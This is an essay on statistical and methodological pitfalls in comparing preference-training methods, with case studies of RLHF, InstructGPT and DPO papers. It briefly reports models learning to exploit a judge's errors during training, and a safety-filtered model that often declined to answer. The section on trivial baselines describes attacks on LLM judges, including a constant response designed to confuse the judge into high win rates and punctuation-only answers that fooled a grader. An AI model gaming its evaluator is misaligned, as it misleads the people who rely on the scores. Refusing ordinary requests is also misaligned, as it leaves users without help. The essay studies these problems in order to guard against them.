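A new method can beat its baseline because it produces a better model, but also because the prompts happened to suit it, because one training run was lucky, or because the judge rewards something other than quality. The following steps rule out as many of these explanations as possible:

1. Give both models the same prompts, and leave out any prompts that helped to choose settings.
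2. Set the same limit on response length for both.
3. Show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and average the two verdicts.
4. Choose a judge unrelated to either model, to the anchor, and to any model that supplied training data.
5. Have the judge compare the method directly with its baseline where possible.
6. Report the difference with a 95% interval.

Models compared under the same length limit can use different temperatures when the temperature is part of the method. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues let every model write up to 300 tokens. They used a temperature of 0.7 for most models but 1.0 for best-of-n, because reranking works better when the responses vary.

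The order in which a judge sees two responses can affect its choice more than their quality does. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used models from four open-weight families as judges: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% when Gemma 2 was the judge, compared with an expected 50% for a judge choosing at random.

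When a judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, averaging the two verdicts produces a tie whenever they conflict. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also makes real differences look smaller. If 55% of pairs end as ties, each counted as half a win, and the new method wins 60% of the rest, its win rate is only 54.5%. Researchers should therefore report how often the judge's verdicts conflicted, and replace a judge whose verdicts conflict on most pairs.

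### The error on one gap

AlpacaFarm's human win rates against its anchor were 55.1% for PPO, with a standard error of 1.7 points, and 50.7% for best-of-n, with a standard error of 1.8. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the 4.4-point gap is

$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
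|---|---|---|---|
| PPO over SFT | 10.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 to 15.5 |
| Best-of-n over SFT | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 11.3 |
| PPO over best-of-n | 4.4 | 2.5 | −0.5 to 9.3 |

Both methods beat SFT, but PPO's lead over best-of-n is not significant at the usual 5% level. The interval also includes a lead of nine points, so the two methods may still differ.

However, the errors are probably not independent, because both models responded to the same prompts and faced the same anchor responses. On a prompt where the anchor did badly, both were likely to win. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each prompt first and then the standard error of those differences. The result is the same as

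$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts.

Suppose that on 600 prompts, models A and B both beat the anchor on 240 and both lose on 210. Only A wins on 90, and only B wins on 60. A's win rate is 55% and B's is 50%. If the two rates are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from −0.6 to 10.6. The same judgements can instead be compared prompt by prompt. The differences are then 1 on 90 prompts, −1 on 60 and 0 on the other 450, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from 1.0 to 9.0, so A's lead is significant.

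The 4.4-point gap between PPO and best-of-n would be significant if the correlation were above about 0.18. AlpacaFarm's results table doesn't include the correlation, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that across many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models was about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation of around 0.5. A similar correlation here would reduce the standard error to 1.75 points and give an interval from 1.0 to 7.8. But most of Wang's benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Crowdworkers' verdicts are noisier, and noise lowers the correlation, so without the per-prompt verdicts it remains uncertain whether PPO's lead was significant.

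A direct comparison avoids the problem. If crowdworkers had compared PPO with best-of-n on all 805 prompts and preferred PPO 54.4% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, the interval would have run from about 51% to 58%.

Part of the remaining error comes from the choice of prompts and part from chance in how each model responds. Averaging over several responses per prompt reduces only the second part. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant with one response per problem and no pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. If researchers can get more prompts, though, adding them is usually a better use of the same number of judgements than adding responses, because it reduces both kinds of error.

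Repeated judgements on one prompt are not separate evidence. Judging 805 pairs in both orders produces 1,610 verdicts from only 805 prompts. Researchers should therefore average the verdicts for each prompt before calculating the error. The same applies to related prompts, such as translations of one question. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now does the paired and grouped calculations.

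### Variation between training runs

All these intervals describe two particular trained models, which is enough for a developer choosing which of the two to release. To claim that one *method* is better than another, researchers also have to account for variation between training seeds, which they can't measure by testing the same two models on more prompts.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Late in the project, after building five more training datasets to try to raise accuracy, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

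The standard deviation between these runs was 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, each method needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where σ is that standard deviation. This comes to 11 runs per method for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2 points. These numbers are very rough, because three runs say little about σ. By the usual formula, it could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

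Seeds could also change the conclusion about PPO and best-of-n. Suppose each method's win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to the 2.3 that Li measured for DPO's accuracy in mathematics. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between prompts, the standard error of the gap would rise from 1.75 to 3.3 points, and the 4.4-point lead would no longer be significant. Averaging five runs of each method would lower the standard error to about 2.2 points, just enough to make the lead significant again.

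Safety results vary between runs too. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Sometimes a few runs fail badly while the rest are fine. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training. The trained models' average change on seven standard benchmarks was −9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because some runs collapsed. Win rates can miss this. When a small reward model served as the judge, some models beat their SFT starting point more than 90% of the time while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points. Researchers should therefore run a few ordinary benchmarks alongside the preference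 test and report every run.

When preference training starts from an SFT model, researchers can pair the runs as well as the prompts. They train an SFT model with each seed, continue training it with DPO, and calculate the gain for that seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) did this with five seeds for models that describe another model's internal activity in words. DPO raised the main score by an average of 0.089, and the gains had a standard deviation of 0.010 across the five seeds, so a lucky run could not explain the improvement.

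### Responses of different lengths

Preference training usually makes responses longer, as it did in AlpacaFarm. Judges' preference for longer responses can then exaggerate the trained model's lead over its SFT baseline in every run and on every set of prompts.

Longer responses sometimes contain useful detail. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, AlpacaFarm's SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence, while the PPO model gave a numbered list and explained each cause. Many users would find the longer response more useful, so a fair evaluation should report both the ordinary win rate and an estimate of the win rate at equal length.

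Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, make this estimate with a regression. They model the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's response to the anchor's as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

The function σ is the same as in the DPO loss, θ is the model's general advantage over the anchor, ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two responses, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdict. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for prompts that the anchor handles unusually well or badly.

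The adjusted win rate is the average, over all prompts, of the probabilities that the formula predicts when it has been fitted to the judge's verdicts and the length term is set to zero. For example, suppose θ and the prompt term add up to −0.4 on one prompt, φ is 0.8, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the predicted chance of winning is 55% with the length term and 40% without it.

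The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When GPT-4 Turbo was compared against its own ordinary responses, its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the correction, these rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain that rise (p = 0.07).

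Open models trained with RLHF fell the most in the rankings after the correction. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and using best-of-16, dropped eight places as its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. A version of GPT-4 that wrote less than half as much rose 20 places, from 15.8% to 30.2%. A study that reports only uncorrected win rates may therefore exaggerate what preference training achieved.

When one model nearly always writes more than the anchor, few pairs are close in length, so the regression's estimate depends on whether its formula is right. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead compares responses of similar length. For its benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five anchor responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares each model response with the anchor response in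 the same range.

Hu and colleagues used both benchmarks to test Tulu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO.

| Model size | Average words, before and after DPO | AlpacaEval win rate | Gain | AdapAlpaca win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 and 283 | 3.60% to 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% to 9.04% | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 and 277 | 4.35% to 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% to 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 and 267 | 7.34% to 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% to 17.90% | 6.96 |

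DPO improved all three models even when the lengths matched, so length can't explain the whole gain. Matching the lengths reduced the gain by 32% for the smallest model, 21% for the middle one and 16% for the largest. Elo points suit such low win rates better. In Elo points, the gains fell from 154 to 82, from 170 to 95 and from 148 to 100, a drop of about a third to a half.

Both sets of figures are uncertain. With 805 prompts, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of roughly 2 points at each size. This is larger than the difference itself, though pairing would reduce the error. The reduction is more believable because it appeared at all three sizes. DPO's longer responses also often fell into a different length range from the SFT model's, so the two models were sometimes compared with different anchor responses. If GPT-4 writes better at some lengths than at others,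 this could change the gain.

Hu and colleagues compared both methods with human verdicts, using GPT-4 responses to three kinds of prompt. They criticise the length-controlled score because it was 35.2% for concise responses, which people preferred only 10.8% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the score estimates preference at equal length, while people compared responses of different lengths. Human verdicts on AdapAlpaca's length-matched pairs are a better standard.

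| GPT-4's instructions | Human win rate, matched lengths | AdapAlpaca | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

By this standard, the regression was wrong by 2 to 10 points and AdapAlpaca by about 1. AdapAlpaca had an advantage because people judged its own pairs. Still, people slightly preferred the detailed, relevant and logical responses to those that were only detailed, while the regression ranked them the other way around. The simplest check when comparing a method directly with its baseline is to calculate the win rate separately for pairs of responses with similar lengths.

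### Trivial baselines as a test of the judge

A trivial baseline is a system that can't be good, such as one that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. A sound judge should almost never prefer it. If it wins more than a few comparisons, something is wrong with the judge, its instructions or the code that reads its verdicts. This test takes little compute because no model has to generate the baseline's responses.

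Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested three popular benchmarks by submitting the same response to every prompt. Ordinary constant responses, such as text praising its own quality, won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. They then wrote a response designed to confuse the judge about which text to evaluate. It answered none of the prompts, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. Its win rate without the length correction was 76.9%, so the correction made the error larger. The same response scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

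A simple constant baseline would therefore have missed this weakness. It can catch an ordinary fault in an evaluation, but it can't show that a judge is safe from deliberate manipulation. For a public leaderboard, someone should also read a sample of the winning responses.

Later work has improved the defences without solving the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is correct, and GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only responses up to 35% of the time. Judges trained to resist such responses almost never accepted them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared 15 kinds of attack and 8 defences. Having another model screen each response for manipulation offered a good balance between security and usefulness, though it requires one extra call per response. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges are still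 broadly vulnerable, and rewording their instructions can by itself change how well they resist attacks by up to 40 percentage points.

Researchers who compare only their own models don't have to worry about someone cheating, but a model trained on a judge's preferences can still learn to exploit the judge's errors. This probably happened in the runs where accuracy collapsed. Using a different judge for the evaluation makes such exploitation easier to detect.

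A second easy test is to compare two sets of responses from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls this a null test. The win rate should be close to 50%. If, over repeated tests, its 95% interval excludes 50% more than about one time in twenty, the intervals are too narrow or the procedure favours one side.

### Judges related to the models

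An AI judge may favour its own responses, or those of models from the same family, but this is difficult to measure because a strong judge's own responses may really be better. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge responses from all four, though no model judged its own. Qwen judges gave Qwen models 62.0% of the available support, while judges from the other families gave them 54.4%. Yi judges gave Yi models 49.7%, while judges from the other families gave them 42.1%. In both cases, only the difference of 7.6 points suggests favouritism. Without the other families' judgments as a baseline, the Qwen judges would look strongly biased and the Yi judges neutral.

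By this measure, all four families favoured their own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and 6.7 on average. That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten. Much of the bias seems to come from familiarity, as judges tended to prefer text they found more predictable.

Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own model family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge favoured its own by 2.6, but a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than other judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to adjust for quality and found no significant favouritism in three families.

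Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook judges' uncertainty for self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to identify which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced that answer with another model's equally poor one and measured how often the judge picked it. That rate accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the earlier results were no longer significant.

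Some bias remained, mostly in larger judges. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Qwen2.5 judges with up to 3 billion parameters showed none, but the 32-billion-parameter judge was 11.9 points more likely to pick its own inferior response than another model's. Evaluators generally use large models as judges, so the smaller estimates are only partly reassuring.

Hiding the models' names doesn't stop a model acting as judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names made the bias about 8% smaller.

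When a method and its baseline start from the same model, as they often do, a judge from that model's family should favour both about equally. This favouritism matters more when the two come from different model families, or when only one of them was trained on text the judge wrote.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI judge rates models trained on the judge's own responses. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B respond to the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of responses. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged their two "students" against each other, each favoured its own. The leakage score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, this would correspond to each winning about 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other. The bias did not appear between GPT-4o and Llama,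 where the score was −0.1%.

The leakage score was much lower, at 5.2%, when students learned by DPO from the teacher's choices between responses than when they imitated its text. A GPT-4o judge may therefore favour an SFT baseline trained on GPT-4o's responses more than a DPO model trained on GPT-4o's preferences, and understate what DPO added. If the SFT baseline learned from human writing and only the new method used GPT-4o's text, the judge may instead overstate the new method's gain.

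Using another model from the teacher's family as the judge reduces the bias but may not remove it. The score was 8.9% with a closely related judge, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's student, and 2.8% with an older model from the family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge from another developer is safer if it didn't learn from the same teacher.

When no independent judge is good enough, researchers can use several judges from different families and report each one's result separately. If the new method wins only with the judge related to it, the result is weak. Researchers can also use human verdicts to correct a judge. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4's student models to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student than wrongly rejected it. Neither telling GPT-4 to avoid bias nor paraphrasing the responses helped, but adjusting its scores with a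 separate set of examples reduced the imbalance from 17.8 points to 7.3.

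## Judging a published comparison that lacks a baseline

Researchers who notice a missing baseline in their own study can go back and run it. Readers of a published paper usually can't, but they can still work out what its results support:

1. Write down the claim.
2. List the baselines that the researchers compared with.
3. For each missing baseline, name the simpler explanation it would have tested.
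4. Assume those explanations are true, and state the strongest claim that survives.

The table does this for three papers that researchers still cite as evidence about training methods, although the models are long out of date.

| Claim | Baselines reported | Missing baseline | Rival explanation | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF produces a helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic's RLHF paper, 2022) | Context-distilled models, professional writers, best-of-n from an earlier stage | SFT on the same data | Imitating the preferred responses would have worked as well | Human data and RLHF together improved on the starting model |
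| Human feedback makes GPT-3 follow instructions better (InstructGPT, 2022) | GPT-3 with and without a prompt, SFT, two models trained on public tasks | SFT with an equal labelling budget, best-of-n | More demonstrations, or reranking, would have worked as well | Rankings and PPO improved on this SFT model |
| DPO is at least as good as PPO in dialogue (DPO paper, 2023) | Prompted base model, SFT on preferred responses, best-of-128 | A working PPO model | A sound PPO model would have beaten DPO | DPO beat SFT and roughly matched best-of-128 |

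### Anthropic's RLHF assistant

Bai and colleagues compared their RLHF models with context-distilled models, which had learned from a prompt but not from human judgements. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the RLHF models. The final RLHF models had learned from about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, so this shows that the human data and the training together improved the assistant.

Apart from context distillation, the fine-tuning was purely reinforcement learning. The team could have trained an SFT model on the preferred responses from the same comparisons. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning from the data and how much came from learning from preferences.

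The comparison with professional writers is the closest substitute for the missing baseline, since SFT models often learn from writing of this kind. In their summary, Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers preferred the assistant to the writers about 57% of the time. Their fuller account gives 56% for the helpful and harmless model (a lead of 42 Elo points) and 51% for the helpful-only model (7 points). It is odd that the helpful-only model scored lower, because crowdworkers otherwise found it more helpful. The team thinks the writers' prompts were unlike the crowdworkers' usual conversations.

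The writers made up both the questions and the answers, and Bai and colleagues call many of the questions "softball questions". One writer asked for an explanation of fracking, then began the answer by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works. Beating such answers doesn't show that the assistant was better than an SFT model trained on good demonstrations.

The way the team chose the assistant's responses also matters. For each prompt, they generated 17 responses, ranked them with their own preference model and showed crowdworkers the median one. This avoids cherry-picking, but it can exaggerate a small lead. If 60% of a model's responses to every prompt were better than the writer's, a random response would win 60% of the time, but the median of 17 would win about 80%, assuming the preference model ranked them correctly. The effect is smaller when some prompts are much easier for the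 model than others.

Bai and colleagues also tested best-of-n reranking on a context-distilled model, and results improved as n increased, up to 64. Their final RLHF models seemed to do about as well as best-of-64, or better. But the researchers warn that the scores are not directly comparable, because the best-of-n experiment came from an earlier stage with different data and settings. The experiment shows that reranking helps, but not how much reinforcement learning adds beyond reranking.

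A missing baseline is a fault only if the claim needs it. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF works, and the context-distilled model is a good baseline for that question because training started from it. The missing SFT baseline matters for whether RLHF is necessary. They come close to claiming that it is when they call feedback collection, preference modelling and RLHF "the only essential steps". Their results show that these steps were enough, but to show that RLHF was essential, they would have had to train a model on the same data without it.

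The team did run a careful control for another claim, that it helps to keep collecting new comparisons from the latest RLHF models. The models trained this way had better settings and about 20% more data than the earlier ones, so the researchers trained two more models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One learned only from comparisons of the context-distilled model's responses. The other learned from an equal mixture of comparisons of responses from the context-distilled model, best-of-n sampling and RLHF models. Crowdworkers preferred the second model, so extra data and better settings can't explain the whole gain. But the best-of-n data may have contributed to the gain, so the result supports collecting data from better models in general, not from RLHF models in particular.

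One of the reported baselines weakens the claim in the paper's summary that RLHF improves programming ability. RLHF improved the larger models that the team had fine-tuned on Python code, but a prompt containing a couple of coding examples improved them slightly more, without further training.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues reported more baselines. These are the win rates of the largest InstructGPT model in direct comparisons:

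| Opponent | What the opponent had | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretraining only | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with a prompt | A few worked examples | 71% ± 4 |
| FLAN model | About a million examples of public tasks | 78% ± 4 |
| T0 model | About a million examples of public tasks | 79% ± 4 |
| SFT model | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | 73.4% ± 2 |

The prompted model was about as hard to beat as the SFT model, even though two researchers had spent only an hour each looking for good prompts. The reward model chose the best of the four they found. Ouyang and colleagues still rank SFT clearly above prompting, based on comparisons with the SFT anchor. Direct win rates can disagree with rankings made through an anchor, so it helps to check which kind a paper reports.

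The wins over the FLAN and T0 models depend heavily on the training data. Against the SFT model, which had no preference training, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%, deficits of about 149 and 175 Elo points. Ouyang and colleagues explain that public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

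The researchers also ruled out two other explanations. InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of the contractors who trained it, but contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it about as often as those who had. The test prompts might also have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but the results were similar with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

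The compared models still differed in the amount of human labelling they used. To rank four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, contractors read at least 132,000 responses, about ten for every prompt in the SFT data. Each ranking gives 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. The 73.4% win rate measures the combined effect of this extra labelling and PPO, so it doesn't show whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have achieved as much.

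The baselines also don't include best-of-n or SFT on the top-ranked responses. The team already had the reward model and the rankings, so neither would have needed new human data. Without best-of-n, we can't tell how much of the improvement required reinforcement learning.

Neither InstructGPT nor any other single paper can supply the SFT result missing from Anthropic's paper, because a model's lead over SFT, as a share of its lead over the untuned model, varies too much between studies. InstructGPT led plain GPT-3 by about 301 Elo points and the SFT model by about 176, or 59% as much. In AlpacaFarm, PPO's lead over SFT was only 15% of its lead over the untuned model.

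### DPO's dialogue experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in dialogue on Anthropic's public preference data. There was no standard SFT model for this task, so they made one by training a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred responses. They used it as the starting point for DPO, as a baseline, and as the source of responses for best-of-128. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the anchor, the preferred response to each test prompt.

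This experiment includes the baseline that Anthropic's paper lacks. The SFT model and the DPO model both learned from the preferred responses, so DPO's lead must come from the rejected responses or from the additional training. DPO also did at least as well as best-of-128 but generated only one response per request. Among methods that used similar compute, only DPO beat the anchor.

The experiment has no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a published PPO model that another group had trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. Judging by its name, the PPO model had six billion parameters, more than twice as many as Pythia-2.8B. When a trained model can't beat a smaller untuned one, something is probably wrong with its training or its prompt format. The team was therefore right not to present this result as a win for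 DPO.

Direct Preference Optimization has no PPO baseline for dialogue. It instead treats best-of-128 as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance", because of its summarisation results and because best-of-n and PPO optimise the same reward. But its introduction describes DPO as at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF in dialogue, without mentioning the proxy. If PPO were slightly better than best-of-n on this task, as it was in AlpacaFarm, DPO could match best-of-128 and still perform worse than PPO.

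The paper compares DPO directly with PPO only on other tasks. In summarisation, where the team had a working PPO model, DPO had the higher win rate against human-written summaries. Both models were trained on Reddit posts, and the gap was larger on news articles, where DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. These results are a reason to expect DPO to do well in dialogue, but they don't replace the missing comparison with PPO on that task.

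### Comparing DPO with a working PPO model

Two teams ran the comparison in 2024. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with both methods on the same Anthropic data. They also used the same anchor and GPT-4 instructions as Rafailov and colleagues. With ties counted as half a win, PPO's win rate against the anchor was 67.5% and DPO's was 65.5%.

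They also compared PPO directly with DPO and with iterative DPO, in which the model generates new responses and a reward model labels them.

| Opponent | PPO wins, ties and losses, GPT-4 judging | PPO's win rate | PPO wins, ties and losses, people judging | PPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42, 28, 30 | 56% | 45, 26, 29 | 58% |
| Iterative DPO | 36, 36, 28 | 54% | 38, 29, 33 | 52.5% |

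GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, so its 56% figure has a 95% interval from about 48% to 64%. The human judges also favored PPO, but GPT-4 agreed with them only about 60% of the time. PPO was probably a little better on this data. Its lead was smaller when DPO also learned from new responses, so part of PPO's advantage may come from training on the model's own responses rather than from the algorithm itself.

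Xu and colleagues tuned both methods. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and three values of β. For PPO, they tried four values of β and added three improvements, including larger batches. In dialogue, the improvements raised PPO's score from a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718, compared with 0.532 for SFT and 0.611 for DPO. In programming, they raised the share of the easiest problems that PPO solved on one benchmark from 18.0% to 44.4%. The SFT model solved 38.6%, so researchers who used the weaker PPO as a baseline would have concluded that PPO made the model worse at programming.

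The experiment is also relevant to the gap in Anthropic's paper. PPO had a 72.5% win rate against the SFT model, so preference training can improve considerably on SFT with this data. But the experiment used a different model and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much preference training contributed to Anthropic's assistant.

A safety experiment by the same team shows how strongly the starting model and the data can affect such comparisons. It used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. When both methods started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 55.4% of DPO's. Further SFT on safe responses before DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing the preference pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%.

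PPO led by 44 points on safety in the first comparison, but filtering the data in the same way lowered PPO's figure to 94.9%, slightly below DPO's. Both filtered models were also less helpful, and the PPO model often declined to answer. The 44-point lead therefore depended on the set-up, but the filtered comparison doesn't show that DPO is safer, because the two methods may not have started from the same model.

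*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets. Both methods started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, an open model, and used the same labelled data. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
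|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered much more. DPO scored 6.3 points higher with UltraFeedback than with the Chatbot Arena data, nine times PPO's average lead. On Anthropic's data, the two methods were practically tied.

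Most of these benchmarks don't measure which response a judge prefers. AlpacaEval 2 does, and PPO led on it by an average of 3.4 points. An average lead can also come from a single dataset. PPO led by an average of 2.3 points on safety, but only because of the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On each of the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. The starting model scored 91.8, so both methods had made it much less safe on the Chatbot Arena data.

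Ivison and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that best-of-n can stand in for PPO. They used several reward models both to choose the best of 16 responses and to train models with PPO. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-16 improved on SFT by 5.8 points. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data increased this gain to 10.3 points, but raised PPO's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. A third reward model was better than the first for best-of-16 but worse for PPO. The best-of-16 results cover fewer benchmarks, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Still, the best-of-128 result in the DPO paper is weak evidence of how well PPO would have done.

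But in the later, equal tuning searches by Spangher and colleagues, a version of DPO that collected new preferences during training did better than PPO on Anthropic's data. Together, these studies suggest that learning from new responses helps and that neither algorithm is reliably better in dialogue. To support a claim that a new method beats existing preference training, a comparison should therefore include both PPO and DPO as baselines.

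### Releases that include every stage

Ivison and colleagues trained models based on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, released the models, data and code, and reported scores for successive stages of training.

| Model | Average, Llama 2 13B | Average, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| SFT, then PPO with a reward model of the same size | 62.2 | 64.9 |
| SFT, then PPO with a 70B reward model | 62.8 | 65.8 |
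| The same, with extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | 58.9 |

A reader can use this table to test several claims without running any experiments. For the Llama 2 models, DPO accounts for 4.2 of the 6 points between SFT and the best model. Replacing DPO with PPO adds 1.2, and the larger reward model adds 0.6. The last row shows that the extra prompts badly damaged the Llama 3 model, which scored below its own SFT checkpoint. A report that gave only that final score would have made preference training in general look harmful.

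Llama 2 Chat, Meta's assistant, also went through SFT and PPO, but the comparison includes only its final version. It scored 24.7 on reasoning, while the untuned Llama 2 scored 37.0. Without scores for the stages in between, readers can't tell whether SFT, PPO or something else caused the drop.

Some newer open models, such as Tülu 3 8B and several OLMo 3 models, have a checkpoint for each training stage, so researchers can compare the SFT and preference-trained versions using their own prompts and judge. They can't do this for a model that is available only in its final form, even if the developer publishes many benchmark scores.

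### When nobody can run the baseline

If the original models are unavailable, researchers can sometimes run the missing baseline on another model. Anthropic's public data made this possible for the SFT baseline. Such a test can show whether the rival explanation is plausible, but not how much of the original study's result it explains.

Using a released checkpoint as the baseline often takes the fewest resources. The checkpoint should reproduce its published score and beat the model it started from on the task it was trained for. If it doesn't beat that model and researchers can't find the fault, they should report the result without counting it as a win, as Rafailov and colleagues did.

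Otherwise, the claim has to be narrower. The DPO paper could have claimed that in dialogue DPO beat SFT on the preferred responses and did about as well as best-of-128. That claim would still have been useful and would not have depended on how well PPO performs.

*CAPO* (2025) introduces a preference method for several languages and compares it with the starting model, DPO and two related methods. It leaves out SFT because earlier studies had found DPO better, and RLHF because DPO is more efficient. The baselines are enough to support the claim that the new method improves on DPO. But the earlier studies used other data, so without an SFT baseline the comparison can't show how much of the total gain required training on preferences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, so SFT on those responses might explain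 a good part of the gain. Efficiency is a good reason to choose DPO over RLHF, but it doesn't show which gives better responses.

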